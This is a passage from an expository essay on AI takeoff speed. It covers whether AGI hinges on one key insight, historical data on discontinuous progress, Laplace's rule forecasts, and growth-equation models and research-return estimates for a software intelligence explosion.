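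For the step to AI+, he relied on what he called an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. If someone creates AI by such a method, AI+ should follow soon after. The step to AI++ depends on his proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each system can design a successor 10% more capable than itself. Capability then doubles in a little over seven generations, regardless of when the first system is built. Doubling takes just over seven years if each generation takes a year, and under two months if each takes a week. The thesis might be false, since being 10% more intelligent may not make a designer 10% better.

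Chalmers's intervals are related in one way, because the method people use to reach AI affects whether it can be extended. He noted that biological reproduction, the usual way of producing human-level intelligence, isn't obviously extendible, and neither is brain emulation. Beyond a certain point, a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same mind. Programs that learn from data are more promising, because their makers can change the algorithm or train a larger system.

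Two worlds could each take sixty years to reach AGI in different ways. In one, AGI arrives when brain scanners finally become good enough. In the other, it arrives through machine learning, and the developers can train a larger version the same month. A fast takeoff is more likely in the second world. A forecaster who knew only that AGI had taken sixty years could not tell which world they were in, but knowing how it was built would help them considerably in predicting the speed of takeoff.

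## Whether AGI depends on one key insight

The time until AGI and the takeoff time are easiest to separate if AGI depends on a key insight, meaning a single idea or small set of ideas that is necessary for AGI and would soon let somebody build it. In that case, AI systems achieve little and contribute almost nothing to AI research until someone finds the insight, after which nearly everything works. The time until AGI is then the time people spend looking for the insight. The takeoff time depends on what the insight makes possible, and a long search is little evidence about that.

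If AGI requires many insights instead, the time until AGI and the speed of progress after it are harder to separate. Suppose it takes twenty improvements and researchers find one every three years. A system with fifteen of them is probably good enough to sell, and it may help its makers find the sixteenth, so AI research could speed up for years before AGI. If superintelligence takes another twenty improvements of similar difficulty, the earlier pace helps estimate the remaining work, which would take human researchers about sixty years without AI's help.

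### The last gear

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), a post from his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems". Calculus is his main example. He also imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, and later the ability to add six to odd numbers. Eventually they have so many special cases that general addition would no longer help them survive, so they never evolve it. Someone who understands addition doesn't need any of the special cases.

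Insights in this sense can lead to other insights, but Yudkowsky pointed out that they don't repeat. Nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus that is twice as powerful. A key insight could therefore explain one large jump in AI capability, but continued growth after that would need another cause.

Eight days later, Yudkowsky suggested that general intelligence might be like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". He cited human evolution as evidence. By his figures, we share 95% of our DNA with chimpanzees, and our ancestors separated from theirs only a few million years ago. He added that the overall anatomy of the two brains has not diverged very much. He also mentioned the sudden improvement in tools and other artefacts that came with Cro-Magnon people a few tens of thousands of years ago.

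Yudkowsky thought this supported the idea only "lightly". A few million years is long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation, so humans may be the result of many changes rather than a final one. He had preferred that explanation in the earlier post. Modelling other individuals might have improved self-modelling, which made language possible, which led to politics and so to selection for outwitting rivals. On that account, our ancestors "fell up the stairs" because each step made the next more likely. He also granted that none of this might apply to machines that people design.

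Our ancestors' brains must have been useful at every stage, because natural selection keeps only what already works. They can't have been useless until one last part was added. Yudkowsky considered what the final changes could have been, and one possibility was a change in motivation, with early humans becoming more curious and using much the same brainpower differently. In that case he would expect no jump in AI, because programmers could give a system that motivation at any stage.

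Human evolution is also a single case, and its results took a long time to appear. People with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and Yudkowsky himself attributed much of what followed to farming, writing and specialised professions. An AI could start with all of that knowledge, so it wouldn't have to take as long, but we can't infer from the comparison with chimpanzees how long it would take.

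### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, argued much more specifically that an insight is missing. He doesn't believe large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. His test was whether an AI could write a business plan, start a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. Groups of people do this without help from anything more intelligent, so some algorithm must be capable of it, and he thinks LLMs are the wrong kind of algorithm.

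Byrnes thinks the right kind is in the human cortex, which he describes as roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers. In his view, the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random settings. The algorithm can't be very long, because the human genome has only about 25,000 genes and they have to specify the rest of the body too. People later invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and nobody has turned any of them into a program with the cortex's abilities. Byrnes calls what is missing a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

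Once the key insight is discovered, he expects training the new kind of AI to take a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used to train GPT-4 in 2022. He guesses that one consumer graphics card could train and run a human-level system, although developers would probably use more chips and finish training in a couple of weeks. He expects zero to thirty person-years of research between the first version that does anything impressive and superintelligence, whereas he reads the *AI 2027* scenario as assuming millions.

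In calendar time, Byrnes allows at most two years between the point where the method seems irrelevant to AGI and the arrival of superintelligence. That interval starts before AGI, so the takeoff as this text defines it would be even shorter. He wouldn't rule out a single training run passing both points in the same week.

Byrnes's estimates are so low because of how he thinks such a system would learn. LLMs get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but leaves no obvious way to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks most of the effort goes into reaching the level of a skilled human that way, and that going past it takes very little more. In his view, anything that would stop the system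 from becoming superintelligent would already have stopped it from doing useful intellectual work.

Byrnes's argument for a short takeoff doesn't depend on I. J. Good's loop of machines that design better machines. He expects AI to become good at AI research through the same general competence that makes it good at other things, and he thinks the critical part of the takeoff will be over by then. Self-improvement would shorten a takeoff that he already expects to be short.

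Byrnes expected critics to reply that developers would use extra speed, copies and larger models *before* AI reached human level, to make up for its other weaknesses, and that this would make progress more gradual. He answered that one can say of any single easy improvement that something else must be holding progress back, but not of all of them at once. He thought anyone who expects a gradual takeoff should be able to name a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he couldn't think of one.

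He was much less sure when the insight would come, and tends to say "probably 5 to 25 years", followed by "who knows". On his view, people might wait decades for AGI and then have less than two years between first noticing the new method and superintelligence.

### What his critics answered

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, identified the slow improvement of an inefficient first version as a bottleneck. He expects early systems of the new kind to need perhaps a thousand times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and researchers to take a long time to close the gap. Someone with far more computing power would have trained a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine early versions with LLMs, which would make the change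 smoother.

Greenblatt also doubted that a simple core means quick development. He wrote that you could explain the core of a modern LLM in about thirty pages, but that getting from the basic idea to current systems still took many years of research. Even AlphaZero's method gives mixed support for the idea. He estimated that a program using it would need 30 to 300 times more computing to go from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one. That increase would be easy to supply if the first version used little computing, but hard if it already filled a data centre.

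Byrnes suggested comparing LLMs to the older Go programs, which were decent players, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, if so, LLMs would do a substantial share of human work before the new paradigm arrived. AI would then already have been contributing to research for some time, which the sharpest separation of the two timescales rules out.

Another critic argued that because natural selection finds only changes that help immediately, the brain's algorithm probably consists of several individually useful innovations. There might be twenty, and the genome has room for them. Researchers who had found a few might have an expensive AGI, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker, and the bottleneck would be finding the rest. Someone else objected that engineers don't have to follow evolution's order. The modern steam engine developed step by step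 from cruder machines that all worked, but if you copy its parts one at a time, you may have nothing that runs until you add the last one. Both arguments seem right to me, but neither shows how many parts there are.

Byrnes himself raised the objection that someone would already have found an algorithm worth trillions of dollars. He conceded that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions included wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that players adopted in 2025. These show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but suitcase design never attracted billions of dollars a year in research, as AI does. His comparison with nuclear chain reactions is more persuasive, because nobody could produce one until physicists understood the nucleus, and AI may similarly depend on an advance in neuroscience.

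Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had resisted proof since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize. It was a good example of a valuable problem that stays unsolved, but it was proved with AI in November 2026. That makes Byrnes's prediction that LLMs would remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a search engine, look doubtful. LLMs might even find the missing algorithm themselves. Byrnes had said he wasn't sure he would care if they did, since he was mainly interested in what happens after the discovery. But it would affect how the two intervals are related, because the time until AGI would depend on how fast AI was improving, and AI would have sped up AI research before AGI.

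### How uneven is progress?

Whether one idea could matter so much depends partly on how much ideas usually differ in value, which Hanson calls the "lumpiness" of innovation. Hanson (2018) writes in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that research on innovation shows most of the value usually comes from many small advances, with occasional exceptions such as nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky had offered the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI is different. Hanson replied that one large advance should not change our view of how such advances are distributed, just as one large earthquake doesn't change our view of earthquakes, though two in a row would impress him more.

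Hanson proposed checking whether citations are more unequal in machine learning than in other fields, as they should be if a few ideas matter unusually much there. In most academic fields, citations follow nearly the same distribution once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. He expected machine learning to be no more unequal, but he did not collect the data. The test could miss improvements that have an effect only in combination. A reader's comment under the post gives the example of the first atomic bomb, which required many small improvements. None of them alone increased the largest nuclear explosion anyone could produce, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons.

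According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks intelligence consists of many tools, most of them fairly specialised. Bergal (2019), who took part in that interview, reports that Hanson thought human-level AI was a century or more away. He also expected rapid change after that, so someone can reject the idea that AGI depends on one key insight and still expect a long wait followed by fast progress.

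AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) collected data on 38 technological trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend. The investigation selected trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so ordinary technologies should have fewer.

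Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic modern case. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. But large jumps don't always come from a major insight. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the steamship *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer thought such a large ship was a good idea. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they couldn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop, at which point all the earlier gains in speed counted at once. Of the ten events, Grace connects only nuclear weapons and a high-temperature superconductor with a major change in basic science.

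The AI trends in the study were smoother. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and made deep learning popular, did not produce such a jump either, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. These cases make a sudden leap in AI less likely, but they don't rule out one caused by a new kind of insight.

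More recent work traces the progress of language models to particular ideas. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) attributes only about 20% of nine years of algorithmic gains to the Transformer, the design that nearly all LLMs use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger share for the Transformer by testing the ideas directly.

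They first trained small Transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most changes reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate reductions gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

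Next they trained both types at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach an easy target the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Extended to the training runs of 2023, the trend gives these contributions:

| Change | Saving in computing at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
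| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 times |
| Changes whose benefit does not grow with scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

Savings like these multiply, so each change's share is the logarithm of its saving divided by the logarithm of the total saving. By that measure, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the first two changes, which both depend on scale, together account for 88%.

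Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way, and the result is sensitive to how steeply the LSTM's performance improves with size. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023, which is 6.5 times the total that Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better training data, which may explain part of the difference.

If the figures are roughly right, ideas in AI differ greatly in how much they contribute, and the many small advances Hanson describes added little to this kind of progress. But even the Transformer was not a key insight in the sense that matters here. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it had about a 77-fold advantage over the LSTM at the scale of 2017. They cite an estimate that training budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so a developer who stayed with LSTMs would have been about three years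 behind. That is a large lead for one idea, but LSTMs already worked, and much of the Transformer's benefit came only later, as companies spent more on training.

The same finding weakens the argument that someone would already have found any powerful new method. An idea that helps mainly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, so it might already be published but never tested with enough computing power. Byrnes can't use this reply, however, because his algorithm is supposed to need very little computing power.

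Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, found support for a sudden takeoff in the same research. He estimated that, apart from the Transformer itself, better learning algorithms had improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018. If researchers get close to the best version of a method soon after discovering it, the next method should also mature quickly. He called this weak evidence, partly fitting one of his own examples, in which most of the gains came from outside the core method. Matching the 2019 model GPT-2 cost about $43,000 at the time and $73 seven years later, a factor of roughly 600. He tentatively split this into 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for more efficient use of the hardware and 8 for better data. Only the factor of 5 counts as improvement in the core method, and the remaining factor of 120 still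 took seven years to achieve. Byrnes expects the algorithm he envisions to avoid most of this work because it would depend much less on data and computing.

### Where the gains of 2025 and 2026 came from

Data seems to have mattered more than design after the Transformer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public recipes and public text collections from successive years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Most of the gain in data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, which is accumulated engineering rather than one discovery. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and that many design improvements made larger training runs possible instead of reducing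 the computing that small ones need. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, similarly attributes most software progress to better data and a handful of changes that depend on scale.

These studies concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han note that many of the gains of the previous two years came instead from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This work produced models that reason at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this change improved models as much as using about ten times more computing in pretraining would have.

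Reinforcement learning is the best candidate for a recent insight, but the basic idea is decades old. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, credits its success with LLMs both to real algorithmic breakthroughs and to better pretrained models to start from. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, so reinforcement learning began to work on LLMs once pretrained models could succeed some of the time. Similarly, aeroplanes set a record in 1919 once years of gradual improvement had given them enough range.

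So the public evidence suggests that progress has come mostly from scale, data and engineering, with a few important changes in method. There is less evidence for 2026, because Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations only up to 2023 and Patel and Han only up to 2025, and the leading companies keep much of their work private. One of these companies could have found something as important as the Transformer without outsiders knowing. But AI systems improved a great deal in these years without any publicly known insight of the kind Byrnes describes, and each further year of such progress makes it less likely that AGI requires one.

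### How long might an insight take?

In the simplest model, the insight has the same chance of arriving each year. If that chance is 2%, the average wait is fifty years, and the chance of finding it within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Because the yearly chance stays the same, the average remaining wait after thirty years without the insight is still fifty years.

Nobody knows the yearly chance, though, and a record with no successes doesn't reveal it. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, deals with this by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success in the next trial is

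(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

AI became a field in 1956, when a summer workshop gave it its name. Counting each year to 2026 as a trial gives seventy failures, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. To find the chance for a longer period, we need the probability that the next *m* years all fail too:

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance of failure over the next ten years is 71/81, so the chance of success is 10/81, or about 12%. The same rule gives a 26% chance of success within twenty-five years and 50% within seventy-one. Under this rule, a long wait lowers the estimate, because each failure suggests that the yearly chance is small.

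Before any trials have been observed, the rule oddly gives AGI a 1/2 chance of arriving in the first year. If 1% seems a more reasonable starting assumption, the ten-year probability falls to about 6%. If serious attempts began with deep learning in 2012, there are only fourteen failures to count, and the ten-year probability is 40%. Trials can also be measured in research effort instead of years. If the next ten years see as much AI research as the past seventy, the probability is about one half.

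Another approach is to count past insights. The eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues studied included one change as important as the Transformer. If ideas of that size arrive at random about once every eleven years, the chance of getting all the ones AGI still needs within ten years is 60% if it needs one and 6% if it needs three.

| Assumption | Chance of success within ten years |
|---|---|
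| Laplace's rule, counting from 1956 | 12% |
| The same, with a 1% chance in the first year | 6% |
| Laplace's rule, counting from 2012 | 40% |
| One insight missing, arriving about every 11 years | 60% |
| Three insights missing, arriving at the same rate | 6% |

The estimate depends almost entirely on its assumptions. Two people who agree on the history of AI could still reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten, because one thinks a single idea is missing and the other thinks three are. The rate of discovery is also probably not constant. One person who replied to Byrnes estimated that a training run using as much computation as a human lifetime of thinking cost about $200,000 in 2025, and expected the cost to fall to about $30,000 within five years. If more people can afford such experiments each year, the yearly chance of a discovery should rise.

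Laplace's rule also takes no account of what AI can already do. It gives a 12% chance of AGI within ten years whether the best program of 2026 plays mediocre draughts or helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so direct evidence about current systems can easily outweigh it. If a forecaster thinks today's systems are ten times as likely to look as they do if AGI is less than ten years away than if it is further off, the odds rise from 10 to 71 (12%) to 100 to 71 (about 58%). People will disagree about the factor of ten, but the choice of factor matters much more than whether to start counting in 1950 or 1956. The rule is most useful when there is little else to go on, as in 1970, and as a warning against being too sure that a missing idea will turn up soon.

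These calculations provide no information about takeoff time. They use the number of years or insights so far, so their results would be the same whether the missing idea led to superintelligence in two weeks or only to a slightly better research assistant. If someone published Byrnes's algorithm tomorrow, the 12% would no longer matter, but we would still have to work out how long its first versions would take to improve.

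## What determines how long an intelligence explosion takes

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve itself should either fizzle out or explode. Human brains improve technology, but technology has hardly changed human brains, so progress can be steady. An AI that rewrites itself changes its own ability to make improvements, so its progress would be gradual only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, a target he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

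Later writers put this idea into equations, so we can now ask how narrow the range of conditions for a gradual takeoff is. This matters for takeoff time because a process can be past the threshold for explosive growth and still take years.

### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. The standard model is

dA/dt = *k*A^p

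The left side is the rate at which A rises. The constant *k* (unrelated to the multiplication factor of Fermi's pile) sets the overall pace, so doubling it halves the time A takes to rise from one level to another. The growth exponent p determines the shape of the curve. If p is 1, A grows by the same percentage every year. If p is above 1, the percentage rises as A rises, and if p is below 1, it falls.

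The exponent depends on two features of research. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 52% faster, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, a team of constant size sees its percentage growth fall by about 24% each time A doubles.

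While humans do the research, L doesn't depend on A. Once AI does it, better software means more researchers. With a fixed amount of computing power C, the workforce is L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

So p = 1 + λ − β. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out this derivation but calls the exponent r. Most of this literature uses r for the returns to software research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Both p and r are above 1 if λ is larger than β, and below 1 if it is smaller.

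Away from that threshold, p and r can differ substantially. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, p is 1.2 and r is 1.5. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.1, p is still 1.2 but r is 3. The value of r alone determines whether progress accelerates, and p determines how quickly.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes four months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If p is 1.2, that factor is about 0.87, so the second doubling takes about three and a half months and the tenth takes about five weeks. Ten doublings, which make A about a thousand times larger, take 23 months, compared with 40 months if every doubling took four months. If p is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and ten doublings take 81 months.

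| Growth exponent | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | Twenty doublings (about 1,000,000 times) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | 81 months | 34 years |
| p = 1 | 40 months | 80 months |
| p = 1.2 | 23 months | 29 months |

Yudkowsky was right that values of p above and below 1 lead to very different outcomes. The second ten doublings take six months when p is 1.2 and 27 years when it is 0.8. But "fizzle" is a misleading word for p = 0.8, since A never stops growing. The keyhole between fizzle and explosion is also infinitely narrow only if the curve goes on forever. Over a limited range it is fairly wide. For any p between 0.9 and 1.1, the first thousandfold improvement takes between 30 and 56 months, which most people would call neither a fizzle nor an explosion.

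In Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, each doubling of computing speed took half as long as the last. This corresponds to p = 2, which is much more explosive than anything in the table.

### Generation time

When p is above 1, the standard equation makes A infinite at a finite time, about 31 months after the start in the example with p = 1.2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. The usual view is that the equation might describe part of the process well and then stop applying. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity, though people often treat the two as the same thing.

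If the first doubling takes four months, the second two, the third four thirds, and the *n*th 4/*n*, then ten doublings take less than a year, half as long as with p = 1.2. But A never reaches infinity in finite time, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. No value of p in the equation *k*A^p produces growth in this narrow range. According to Ord, it could occur if each AI researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers, because A would then grow at a rate proportional to A log A.

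That zone becomes much wider when we account for self-improvement happening in rounds. An AI finds a better training method, someone or something uses it to train a successor, and the successor then starts on the next improvement. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Each round adds a finite amount, so A can become infinite only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. For that to happen, the generation time must shrink toward zero quickly enough. Halving every time, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, is quick enough, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on are not. Larger gains per round can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly, since even a system that improved a billionfold every month would still be finite after any number of months.

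Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and plans its work, in seconds. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. Quick changes like new scaffolding affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they probably stop producing improvements if nothing else changes.

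Suppose that each generation in the example doubles A and that no generation can be shorter than two months. With p = 1.2, the doubling time reaches two months at the sixth doubling and stays there. This minimum lengthens the first thousandfold improvement only from 23 months to 25, but it lengthens the next from six months to 20. Growth is still very fast at that stage, but it is exponential, with a constant doubling time.

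This depends on each generation improving A by the same factor. If later generations made larger leaps, growth could keep accelerating despite the floor, though it could never reach infinity. Ord finds a constant factor quite plausible, so he describes an explosion in four phases: progress at human speed, acceleration as AI takes over the research, steady exponential growth at machine speed, and a plateau as A approaches some limit.

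The lack of acceleration in the later phases is little reassurance, because if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate r from the years before AGI, while humans still do most of the work. If the number of researchers and the efficiency of AI both grow at steady rates, the growth in researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In Jones's model, r is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency doubles three times while research input doubles twice, r is 1.5.

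In March 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a paper for the research organisation Forethought, used such ratios from various fields of AI to estimate that r is between 1 and 4. They argued that AI could plausibly cause an explosion through software improvements alone. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden gave r a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

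Davidson and Houlden began with computer vision, which has the best data. Each doubling of the number of researchers had coincided with 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. They doubled this to 2.8 because a more efficient training method can also produce a more capable model, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the initial training. They cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing in their scenario. They cut it again to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear with each new scale of hardware. They then subtracted 0.5, leaving 1.2, because returns will probably worsen by 2030.

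The result, 1.2, is close to the original 1.4 only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Without the correction for hardware scale, it would have been well above 2. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, so it seems best to treat the 1.2 as a rough estimate.

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, made the most recent estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares his figure with earlier work, including a study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues and two estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

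| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of AI | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
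| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, and most of the ranges include 1. Tadepalli gets his figure by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research staff growth of 0.86 a year, both on a logarithmic scale. The staff figure is fairly reliable, but estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of more than ten. The highest he uses, 1.17, is based on the falling price of running models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. The lowest, 0.09, comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that most improvements in training help mainly when computing power grows.

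Resolving that disagreement could settle whether an explosion occurs. In a software-only explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, so gains that depend on larger scale might not be available. If 0.09 is correct, r would be about 0.1, and progress would slow sharply after AI took over the research. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning everything else in his model would remove 24%.

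Ord points out that the long-run behaviour depends on the whole curve, while returns measured over a few years cover only part of it. Near the threshold, differences far too small to detect in such noisy data lead to very different futures.

### From returns to takeoff time

To forecast takeoff time, we need to know r, how fast progress is when the acceleration starts, and how far software can improve before it runs into limits.

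Davidson and Houlden consider AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies the company's intellectual labour by 900, but a simple economic model that accounts for duplicated effort and a fixed supply of chips for experiments gives a research speed-up of 15. Five AI researchers who were asked directly gave answers that implied a speed-up of about 10 for software. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier and weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

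They guess that better software could then make training between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient. Part of this estimate comes from comparing AI with people. If such a system takes 10²⁸ arithmetic operations to train and a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴, matching human learning would be a ten-thousandfold improvement. The rest comes from ways AI might learn better than people do, for example by studying only relevant, well-written material for far longer than a lifetime.

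In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress slows from then on. So Yudkowsky's two outcomes might both happen, first an explosion and then a fizzle.

Combining these ranges, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they will compress more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means the progress AI made in a recent year from better software and more computing power combined.

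Most of the 60% comes from the initial speed-up rather than acceleration. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so software that improves eight times as fast gives four years of total progress per year, even if r is exactly 1. At their median values, the growth exponent p is about 1.05, which makes each doubling only about 3% shorter than the last. Acceleration matters more for the extreme outcomes.

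Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that an AI researcher far better than any human is six years of progress beyond their starting point. If software progress ran at a constant eight times its recent pace, it would cover that distance alone in eighteen months. The *AI 2027* scenario covers about the same distance in eight months, and Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of faster progress than in that scenario.

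The limits on software are the weakest part of the calculation. One of the authors agreed it was fair to say the true uncertainty was much wider than the model allowed, in the comments under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

Another difficulty is that A measures quantity. Standard models treat a more capable AI as equivalent to some number of less capable ones. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord calls what these models describe a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. If quality matters as much as Tadepalli suggests, we can't easily convert a millionfold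 rise in A into a date for superintelligence.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which requires chips. In a software-only explosion, the number of AI researchers multiplies while the number of chips stays the same, so researchers might have to wait a long time to test even very good ideas.

How serious this is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for scarce chips, perhaps by designing smaller or better experiments. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of additional thinking can raise. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion requires in each case:

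- With an elasticity above 1, λ must exceed β, as in the simple model.
- With an elasticity of exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. If labour accounts for half of research effort, λ must be more than twice β.
- With an elasticity below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves.

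To estimate the elasticity, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests computing can substitute for researchers. Measured this way, the elasticity was 2.58, well within the range that allows an intelligence explosion.

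But the largest models were also growing, so an experiment at the scale of the best current model became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that thinking can't replace large experiments at all.

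Neither number deserves much confidence. They come from 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption could badly distort the second estimate in particular, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company had enough computing to run never changed.

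But if, as assumed, companies could afford no more full-scale experiments in 2024 than in 2016, that limit didn't prevent rapid progress in between. Davidson and Houlden make a similar point and add that improvements made after the main training run depend much less on large experiments. AI might also become better than people at predicting from small experiments what will work at full scale.

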